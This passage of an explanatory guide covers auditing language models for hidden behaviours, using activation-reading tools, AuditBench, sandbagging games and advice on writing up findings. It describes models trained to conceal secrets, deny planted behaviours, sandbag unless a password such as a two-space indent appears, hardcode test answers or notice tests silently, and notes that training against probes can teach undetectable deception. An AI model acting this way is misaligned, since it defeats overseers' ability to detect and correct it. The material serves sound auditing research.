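Suppose one encoding has an error of 0.1 and a total activity of 40, and another has an error of 0.5 and a total activity of 8. With $\lambda = 0.02$, their losses are 0.9 and 0.66, so training favours the simpler encoding. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the losses are 0.3 and 0.54, so training favours the more accurate one. Whoever trains the autoencoder therefore decides, by setting $\lambda$, how much detail to give up for a shorter list of features.

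Each feature starts out as a number in a list. To name it, people usually have another language model read the texts that activate it most and write a label. Many features are active on almost any text, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked them by a score that favours rare ones:

$\text{score} = \text{average activity} \times \log\frac{1}{d}$

Here $d$ is the share of ordinary tokens on which the feature is active. A feature with an average activity of 2 that is active on one token in a thousand scores about 14, while one with an activity of 10 that is active on half of all tokens scores about 7.

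For the "gold" model, five of the top 50 labels mentioned gold. Some others were misleading. One label was "terms related to yellow fever and associated viruses", although the tokens closest to that feature were all forms of "yellow". In these experiments, lists of tokens helped more than labels, partly because the secrets were single words or short phrases.

### Changing the activations

With steering, the auditor changes the activations while the model runs and observes what happens to its output. A common way to choose the change is to average the activations over two contrasting sets of inputs, $A$ and $B$, and take the difference:

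$v = \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the two-number version of the lender's chatbot, suppose the activations average (3, 1) for messages from southerners and (1, 2) for messages from northerners. The difference is $v = (2, -1)$. If a northerner's message has activations (1.2, 2.1), adding $v$ with $\alpha = 1$ gives (3.2, 1.1), which is close to the southern average. If the chatbot now recommends the expensive loan, something in that direction affects its recommendations.

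The auditor should also try a change that ought not to matter. The vector (1, 2) is as long as $v$ but at right angles to it. Adding it to the same message gives (2.2, 4.1), which the probe still rates as 10 per cent likely to be from the south. If this also makes the chatbot recommend the expensive loan, the auditor has probably only disrupted the model.

Auditors can also steer a model using a feature from a sparse autoencoder. They amplify the feature by adding its decoder direction to the model's activations, and suppress it by subtracting its current contribution.

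### How a reading becomes evidence

Suppose a feature labelled "financial hardship" is active just before the lender's chatbot recommends the expensive loan to southern customers. This suggests that the chatbot exploits people who are short of money.

The auditor first checks the feature's label in conversation with the model. Messages from northerners in debt don't activate the feature, but messages from wealthy southerners do. The label is wrong, and the feature seems to track district. The error may have arisen because the texts used to write the label came mostly from poor southern districts.

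A feature that represents the customer's district may still not cause the chatbot's loan recommendations. The chatbot has to process the district to understand the message, so the feature could be active without affecting the recommendations. To find out whether it does affect them, the auditor has to change the feature while keeping the message the same.

| Change | Expensive loan recommended, per 100 replies |
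|---|---|
| Southern customers, no change | 60 |
| District in the message changed to a northern one | 10 |
| Feature suppressed | 15 |
| Random direction changed by the same amount | 58 |

With 100 replies in each row, the standard error of a difference is about 7 points or less, so the random change had no detectable effect and suppressing the feature had a large one. Amplifying the feature for northerners should have the opposite effect. If it does, and the replies remain fluent, the auditor has good evidence that the feature helps cause the recommendations.

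If suppressing the feature had made no difference, the feature might have been a by-product, or the model might have carried the same information elsewhere, such as in another layer. A single failed edit therefore doesn't rule out the feature as a cause. Even when an edit works, it doesn't show that the feature is the only cause or explain how the chatbot came to treat southerners this way.

### How well the tools find secrets

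Cywiński and colleagues measured how much such readings help an auditor who doesn't know the answer. Besides the guessing-game models, they trained two other kinds of secret-keeping model. One, a version of Gemma 2 9B, answered as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. The other, based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, followed instructions written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, but refused to reveal them.

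For the two Gemma models, they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. They hadn't done this in an earlier draft, and the tools for reading activations looked unrealistically good. This matches the finding that narrow fine-tuning leaves an unusually clear trace in activation differences.

The auditor in each trial was a small language model that had to guess the secret from one prompt, one reply and the output of one tool. On ordinary prompts, such as a request for a hint, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders each clearly improved its guesses in most settings. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the models before fine-tuning. These readings did not help, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which the original Llama could partly decode. The useful information therefore came mainly from the fine-tuning.

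With direct demands for the secret, the tools still helped uncover the user's gender and the encoded instructions, but less than writing the start of the model's reply or having the model write the user's turn. These simple text methods revealed both secrets more than 90 per cent of the time. The wording mattered a lot, with ten openings for the gender model scoring between 45 and 88 per cent in preliminary tests.

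Almost no method recovered the secret word when the prompt demanded it. Fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the English word, but the model often revealed it when the researchers asked for it in another language and wrote the start of the reply themselves.

Cywiński and colleagues think the internal tools did worse on direct demands because a model can refuse without using its secret, which leaves little for the tools to detect. An auditor should therefore take readings while the model is doing a task that requires the secret. In the guessing game, the auditor could ask for a word unrelated to the secret.

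### Asking a second model about the first

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model it would examine. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. Early in the oracle's own calculation, a program adds each recorded activation vector $v$ to the activations $h$ at one of the placeholders:

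$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$

Dividing $v$ by its length keeps its direction but gives it a length of one, and multiplying by $\|h\|$ makes it as long as the activations already there. Someone can then ask, "What is the secret word in this text?"

The oracles learned from about a million examples. In about 600,000 of them, the oracles had to give the words just before or after the recorded activations. Others were questions about what instructions the examined model had received, or yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it was positive. None of the examples came from a fine-tuned model, but the researchers then tested the oracles on fine-tuned versions, whose secrets appeared nowhere in the text.

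| Task | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations |
| State the encoded instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier tool that reads activations |
| Give facts about fictional people, from a name alone | About 14% | About 5% for an untrained copy of the model |

The comparison figures for the first two tasks come from Cywiński and colleagues. For the secret-word task, they averaged over three words, while the oracle paper describes 20, so that comparison may not be exact. On the third task, an oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent.

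On models fine-tuned to give bad advice, the oracle did about as well as the earlier method based on activation differences. Both typically identified the subject, such as finance, without revealing that anything was wrong with the advice.

The oracle got the secret word right only 21 per cent of the time, although it did better when it received activations only from the marker that opens the model's reply. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often guesses wrongly and usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. The question can also suggest the answer. If an auditor asks whether the chatbot is thinking about southern customers, "yes" may be only a plausible guess.

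### Plain descriptions without a question

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders avoid that problem because nobody asks them anything specific. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents them as an alternative to tools whose output still takes a lot of interpretation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation vector $h$ into a few short paragraphs $z$. The second reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average error:

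$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$

Here $R(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. The idea is that a description must be informative if someone else can reconstruct the original from it. The researchers report the share of the variation in the original vectors that the rebuilt vectors reproduce, which is 0 if the second copy always returns the average vector and 1 if it rebuilds every vector exactly. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

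These descriptions helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the reply, and in one case before the word "vodka", the first obvious cue. The researchers suspected that the training data included prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data. An outsider without the data could have formed the same hypothesis but not confirmed it this way.

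Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to steer the model. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already settled on its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", turned both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. With strong enough steering, the second line no longer ended in "rabbit" and often ended in "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

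That experiment might show only that adding a vector associated with mice makes a model write "mouse". Another experiment addresses this objection. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edit contained no numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public service.

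In a simulated audit, an AI investigator had to explain the behaviour of a model trained to exploit the supposed biases of the program that scored its answers. With a natural language autoencoder, the investigator could find this root cause without the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help it do this. They showed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder didn't help the investigator find significantly more of the individual habits. The explanations from one trained on a later layer never mentioned the root cause.

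### How often the descriptions are false

Many of the specific claims in these descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, which show that claims about a text's theme were right 64 per cent of the time, claims naming a person, place or other entity 28 per cent, and claims about details 24 per cent. False claims were often related to the text's subject. For instance, given a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a real source that the passage didn't mention.

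Independent tests on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, had worse results. The share of claims that were true of the text fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent while the two copies were trained to reconstruct activations. The testers also found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately even when its descriptions are false. They trained one that started from deliberately false descriptions. At the end, 99.3 per cent of its claims were still false, but it reproduced 68 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 per cent for the normal version.

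One possible reason is that the last paragraph of a description seems to matter most. It usually quotes the final token, and even the false descriptions usually quoted that token correctly. The second copy may also learn to decode claims that are false in a consistent way. These tests used one small model and little training data, so the problem may be less severe in larger models, as Anthropic's rates suggest.

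*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes the same two kinds of error, missing details and plausible inventions. It lists several likely causes, including the language habits of the model that writes the description. It proposes rewarding descriptions for recovering both the gist and the details of the original text.

A reading can also reflect the tool's own tendencies rather than the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used the method to describe what had changed in models that each had their own target word. The descriptions rarely mentioned another model's word by mistake, unless that word was generic. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the descriptions of models that had nothing to do with books. An auditor can catch this by running the tool on a model known not to have the suspected behaviour.

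Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more than details, and repeated claims more than single ones. In their tests, claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But they tested only claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Auditors mostly care about claims such as "the model suspects a trap", and nobody has an error rate for those.

### What the tools cost and leave unexplained

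An auditor with the weights still needs to obtain or train most of these tools.

| Tool | What it needs besides the weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Ranked list of tokens |
| Linear probe | Examples with known answers | One probability |
| Sparse autoencoder | Training on a large sample of activations, then labels for the features | List of active features |
| Steering | Contrasting inputs or a known feature | Changed replies |
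| Activation oracle | 10 to 90 hours on one graphics chip for models with 8 to 70 billion weights | Answer to a question |
| Natural language autoencoder | 36 hours on 16 graphics chips for a model with 27 billion weights, plus preparation | A few short paragraphs |

Each trained tool is made for one model, and often for one layer of it. Cywiński and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that others had published, and for Llama 3.3 70B they could find one for only a single layer. Someone auditing a less popular model may find none. Tools often still work on fine-tuned versions of the model they were made for, as the oracles did, so finding out which model another was fine-tuned from can save the auditor a lot of work.

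Running the tools takes time as well. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation vector, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, and records of AI agents at work are often much longer, so the auditor has to choose which parts to read and may miss the important one.

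Other language models also do much of the interpretation. They label the features, write the descriptions and judge the results. If they share a blind spot, adding another model won't reveal it. Every tool also leaves something out. An autoencoder that reproduces 70 per cent of the variation misses the other 30 per cent, which could contain whatever the auditor is looking for. A description of one vector doesn't explain how the model calculated it or how later layers use it.

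### When a model may be hiding something

Auditors have the strongest reason to read a model's internal activity when the model has a reason to mislead them. Training can teach a model to deny something it still acts on, but the information must be present somewhere when it acts. Follow-up questions rely on the model answering honestly, while reading its activations may not.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without mentioning it. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description of the model's internal activity at those tokens referred to a test. They flagged two of the ordinary coding transcripts (4 per cent), both conversations about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. The rate fell or stayed the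 same when they made the prompts more realistic. As expected, it rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away.

The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects it is being tested. In the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's own text did, because the 50 sampled tokens often fell outside the relevant passage.

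Auditors also have good reasons not to rely on internals. In Cywiński and colleagues' experiments, writing the start of the model's reply uncovered planted secrets better than any tool that read activations. Those secrets came from a single round of fine-tuning, and a secret that emerged over several stages of training might be more spread out and harder to read. In the CHIVE tests, tools that read activations didn't help predict the effects of edits. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of the trigger for a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that only that trigger sets off.

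Suspicious words in the descriptions can also mislead. In one test, a rigged calculator gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 for a sum that equals 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the descriptions at that point referred to deception. No such words appeared earlier, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how features affect a particular output, indicated that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied mainly on its own result.

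Developers can make a model's internal activity less reliable as evidence by training against it, just as they can with the chain of thought. If training penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the probe can't detect. An auditor should ask whether the developer used any tools for reading internal activity during training, and should preferably use at least one that the developer didn't.

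Auditors can reasonably rely on internal readings for leads and causal tests, but not to clear a model because the readings turned up nothing. Before giving much weight to an empty result, the auditor could plant a similar secret in a copy of the model and see whether the tool detects it. For the lender's chatbot, the auditor might train a copy to recommend expensive loans to customers over 60 and to deny doing so. If the tool misses that, its failure to find anything about southerners means very little.

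## How often auditors reach the right answer

Researchers can test a whole audit, as well as a single tool, by planting a behaviour in a model without telling the auditors what it is. They can then check the auditors' conclusions, which nobody can do in an ordinary audit because even the model's builders may not know the right answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 auditing game in which three of four human teams found a model's planted tendency to exploit flaws in its training reward. People can't play such a game twice with the same model because they then know the answer. AuditBench instead uses an investigator agent that remembers nothing from earlier runs, so researchers can repeat an audit many times with different tools.

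### How AuditBench works

Each of the main AuditBench models is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, appear only in particular situations.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents reporting that PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour in tests.

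Some of the resulting models readily confessed, so the researchers trained them not to. An automated interrogator drew confessions out of a model playing the part of PRISM-4, and another language model rewrote the answers to remove the admissions. The researchers used these answers in two training methods. One trained the AuditBench models to imitate the rewritten answers. The other, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and the models trained this way confessed less. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

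The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and add to the target's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 settings it had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. Each setting had 896 runs, 16 on each target model.

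### Success rates

The best tools use the three text techniques that work outside the usual chat format: writing the start of the target model's reply, having the target write the user's turn, and giving it plain text to continue. In the batch versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the investigator gets all the target's answers at once.

| What the investigator had | Runs that found the behaviour |
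|---|---|
| Plain conversation only | 35.5% |
| Plain text to continue, in batches | 58.0% |
| User's turn, in batches | 53.2% |
| Started replies, in batches | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques, without batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Success rates differed widely between types of model. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents and then on rewritten answers, but in only 22.2 per cent on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. The best tool found the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of runs on document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0 per cent, so it must have succeeded in only about 31 per cent of runs on the other half. It probably works so well on document-trained models because continuing plain text is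 close to what they did in training.

On the hardest type, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that use the model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest type, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models trained with KTO.

Tools also differed in which behaviours they found. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, the investigator detected a model's habit of deferring to users who are wrong, compared with 17 runs in plain conversation. But it detected a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 in plain conversation. An auditor who has time should probably use both methods, and start the second without looking at the results of the first.

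### From evidence to a conclusion

One planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when the conversation turns to specific legislation. The investigator had little reason to bring up a particular bill, and in plain conversation with a document-trained model it found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs.

The investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder. The tool listed features that were active while the model read 50 general questions, and some of their labels concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. These labels only suggested a topic, so the investigator asked the model about AI policy until it found that the model was biased against regulation of AI in particular.

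Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case to show a tool making a difference. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Even in this case, an activation oracle led to success in 14 runs, and two of the batch tools did so in 15 runs each.

The researchers also tested each tool's output separately, by asking a language model that knew the planted behaviour whether the output pointed to it. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

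In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator had a tool for giving the target plain text to continue, it never used the tool. When it had a tool for writing the start of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing new. The batch tools avoid these problems by producing many varied prompts from a single request.

A tool can also distract investigators from better methods. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with no tool, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator noticed that their answers differed from the ordinary ones and spent its time on the false confessions.

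Investigators can miss the right explanation even when they have good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but the investigator attributed it to flattery.

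This last problem affects human auditors too. Someone who already knows that the lender's chatbot steers southerners towards expensive loans will recognise that a feature tracking district is relevant, but an auditor with 50 features and no theory may see only a list of place names. Researchers who judge a tool by whether its output contains the answer will therefore overestimate how much it helps.

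### False alarms

All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so AuditBench can't measure how often an auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. Wrong guesses also aren't penalised as long as one of the ten is right, whereas a real client would have to investigate the other nine.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested an auditor on models with and without planted flaws. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial and made three flawed copies of each. Each model used 25 facts about a patient. Some predicted death within six months, and the rest predicted death or dependency at six months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times without knowing which were flawed. It could only submit invented patients and read the predictions.

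| Planted flaw | What changed | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated group | Lower predicted risk for patients who met two or three conditions | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed factor | An established risk factor had the opposite effect | 21 of 24 |
| Unjustified step | Predicted risk jumped up or down at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay | 24 of 24 |

The flaws were large. Liu and Yang measured them in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted risk. The log-odds for patients in the underestimated group were reduced by 1, which turns a predicted risk of 50 per cent into 27 per cent. GPT-6 Astra missed only the smallest of the reversals, which it missed in all three runs.

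It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 per cent. But the three runs on each model always agreed, so the repeats added no information. For $n$ runs with $m$ on each model and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the effective number of runs is

$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$

With $\rho = 1$, this gives $72/3 = 24$, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate is 80 to 99 per cent. The same caution applies to AuditBench, where the 896 runs in each setting come from only 56 models, so a difference of a few points between two tools may be due to chance.

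GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of these reports against the model, and 60 per cent failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but smaller than the check required, and some held only for certain patients. The other failed reports, 15 per cent of all those checked, described things the program couldn't find in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw.

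Suppose a regulator has 1,000 such models and 50 of them have a flaw as large as the planted ones. At these rates, GPT-6 Astra would find the flaw in 48 of the 50, but it would also list problems for about 830 of the other 950. If the regulator investigated every model with a listed problem, only about one in 18 would have a flaw that large.

The regulator could do better by checking only the first problem on each list. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. On the models without planted flaws, the first problem passed the program's check in 6 of 24 runs. Keeping only models whose first problem passes would leave about 47 flawed models and 240 others, so about one in six of the models kept would be flawed. Some of the others might have natural faults worth fixing.

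Liu and Yang wrote a script to find the flaws, and it found all 24. They knew which kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it, and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, but its instructions named the three kinds of flaw. The test therefore doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would find a kind it hadn't been told about.

### Auditors facing an opponent

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested human auditors against people who were trying to mislead them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes these games, which were about sandbagging, the practice of a model concealing what it can do. If a dangerous model deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, its developer might release it with too few safeguards.

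A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging. The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were trained to imitate the answers of a much smaller model unless the input contained a hidden password. Oak's password was a two-space indent in its tool descriptions, instead of the usual four, and only then did it show its full ability at hacking exercises. The red team also gave Oak and two of the harmless models odd habits, to attract suspicion.

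In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. In the second, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
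| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small Llama model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would get two or three right on average. The one correct verdict in the first phase, on Oak, was also doubtful, because the team was more confident that Oak sandbagged on a set of reasoning tasks, where it didn't, than on hacking exercises, where it did. The team's confidence percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90 per cent for sandbaggers and at most 50 per cent for harmless models.

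Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they copied those of a real, weaker model. The team was expecting deceit, so it took Baobab's mistakes to be deliberate. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts even argued that the model's score of 49.9 per cent on difficult science questions was suspiciously close to half. The probes pointed to Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to act, partly because they also responded to the double negatives.

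Fine-tuning worked better. The blue team trained a model on one correct worked answer and measured how much its score rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several kinds of task. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points. The method can also raise false alarms. Baobab's science score rose by 10 points although it hadn't been hiding anything.

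Some of the rules made the game harder than a real audit. The blue team couldn't compare the five models with one another or try to trace which models they came from. Yew was a padded copy of the model the team had been given as a trustworthy reference, so using its weights to test its ancestry would probably have cleared it. The red team was also trying to make its models deceive the auditors, which most developers presumably don't do.

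In an earlier trial game, the red team made only a token effort. The blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, was moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar success at Anthropic, where a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. The three saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

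Such small samples allow only weak conclusions. If an auditor catches three saboteurs out of three, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37 per cent, and if the auditor raises no false alarms on two harmless models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78 per cent. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from ten models and one blue team.

### What carries over to real audits

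Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually clear traces. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven methods to train small models to have harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

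Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1 per cent of the time on average. They did so only 10.8 per cent of the time when the researchers instead worked the behaviour into the model's original preference-tuning data, which is closer to how a natural habit might arise, and 16.3 per cent of the time when the model had learned it from another model's outputs. The models had only about a billion weights, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones. But a tool's success on one kind of planted behaviour is a poor guide to its success on another.

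Mixing in unrelated training data, which Minder and colleagues had found to weaken the traces, didn't reliably make the behaviours harder to find. It lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities. Some models trained to answer only "yes" or "no" could no longer explain their decisions when asked. Among 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, the logit lens generally revealed more about those that had kept more general knowledge. Tests on damaged models may therefore underestimate some tools.

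Researchers can also be wrong about what they planted, even in a benchmark like AuditBench, where they are supposed to know the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of their investigator's transcripts and found that they had accidentally trained many KTO models to write past the end of a reply and invent the user's next message. On average, 11.2 per cent of the KTO training examples had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

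Another approach is to test methods on natural behaviours that other researchers have already found. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this with a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. They fine-tuned it on blatant examples of this habit, but let the training change only a share $p$ of a small set of added weights. They then compared the result with training all of those weights:

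$R = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)}$

Here $e$ measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training. The method assumes that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has some tendency towards it. With $p$ at 5 per cent, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to trigger. An auditor who uses this method has to suspect the behaviour but doesn't need to know what sets it off. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The answer key is also weaker than for planted behaviours, because a search that finds no angry outbursts doesn't prove that the model never has them.

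Auditors in these tests also know roughly what to expect. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which reuses the AuditBench investigator, reports that the investigator's instructions mention a possible hidden behaviour inserted into the model. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so has no obvious point at which to stop. But the scoring is stricter than the ten guesses may suggest, because vague conclusions such as "the model seems biased" earn no credit.

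The choice of investigator, by contrast, probably makes AuditBench's rates too low. Claude Haiku 4.5 is much less capable than the best current models, and 25,000 tokens allows only a short investigation. A stronger investigator might use its tools more and recognise what the evidence means, which would narrow the gap that Sheshadri and colleagues found. GPT-6 Astra's 96 per cent doesn't show how much better it would do on AuditBench, because a model with 25 inputs is far easier to explore than a language model.

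These errors could make the measured rates too high or too low, and their sizes are unknown, so neither 58 per cent nor any other rate from these tests is a reliable estimate of the chance that a real audit is right. The comparisons are more useful. They suggest that auditors should try many varied prompts before more elaborate tools, check each reported problem separately, and ask for permission to fine-tune the model if it may be hiding an ability.

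A colleague can plant hidden behaviours in some copies of the model, leave other copies unchanged, and not tell the auditor which are which. This also tests the auditor for false alarms. But an auditor who finds all five planted behaviours could still have a true detection rate as low as 55 per cent, and the rate could be even lower for behaviours that nobody planted.

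## Writing up the findings and handing them to a successor

Suppose an auditor correctly concludes that the invented lender's chatbot steers southern customers towards expensive loans. If the auditor writes only that the chatbot has a regional bias, the lender can't judge how strong the evidence is, and the next auditor has to redo almost all the work.

### What to write down

A more useful entry for this finding might look like the table below. The system prompt is the set of instructions a developer puts before every conversation.

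| Part of the entry | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot recommends the expensive loan more often to customers who say they live in the south |
| Evidence | 60 of 100 replies to southern customers, and 10 of 100 after changing only the district |
| Confidence | Nearly certain that district matters in these conversations, but only about 70 per cent that fine-tuning caused this |
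| Rejected explanation | The chatbot targets people in debt. Northerners who mentioned debts got the recommendation in 9 of 100 replies |
| Not examined | Conversations in other languages (no time) and the fine-tuning data (the lender refused) |
| Version | Checksum of the weights, full system prompt, tools, settings and date |
| Files | Every prompt and reply, the code, and the instructions for the model that graded the replies |

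Such a large gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the auditor knows much less about where the behaviour came from. A single "high confidence" rating for the whole entry would hide that difference, and a successor might never check the weaker claim.

Rejected explanations belong in the write-up, even though they don't look like results. A successor will probably think of debt within an hour and, without an entry on it, test it again. The successor also needs to know how the auditor rejected it. If the northerners had mentioned only small debts, for instance, it might be worth trying large ones. An explanation that the auditor dropped for lack of time belongs under "not examined".

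*PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to register their plan in advance, then document and justify any departure from it. This helps expose selective reporting, because readers can see whether an evaluator planned ten tests but published only three. The record of departures also helps a successor. If the auditor dropped questions about income after two days, for example, something in the model's replies probably prompted the decision.

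A successor who has the raw replies can grade the same evidence again. Gupta and colleagues got very different misalignment rates from identical replies by changing the grading. A successor who has only the old percentage therefore can't tell whether a different new percentage comes from a change in the model or in the grader.

The list of what the auditor couldn't examine should include the questions they wanted to ask. For example, anyone who later gets access to the main model in the Hugging Face break-in would benefit from a list of the experiments the outside investigators would have run on it.

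Readers also need to know what the test was for. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating the evaluation's purpose and the kind of user it represents, because a result for typical users may not apply to malicious ones.

Some of this material should not be published. The UK AI Security Institute, summarising the Canadian advice, gives as examples data on chemical or biological hazards and methods for getting round a model's safeguards. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models. An auditor can add distinctive text to a private test set to help detect later whether a model was trained on the set. The successor still needs the full file, so the original contract should specify who keeps it and whether the successor may read it, including anything the developer redacts from the public version.

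### Audit cards, AEF-1 and assurance levels

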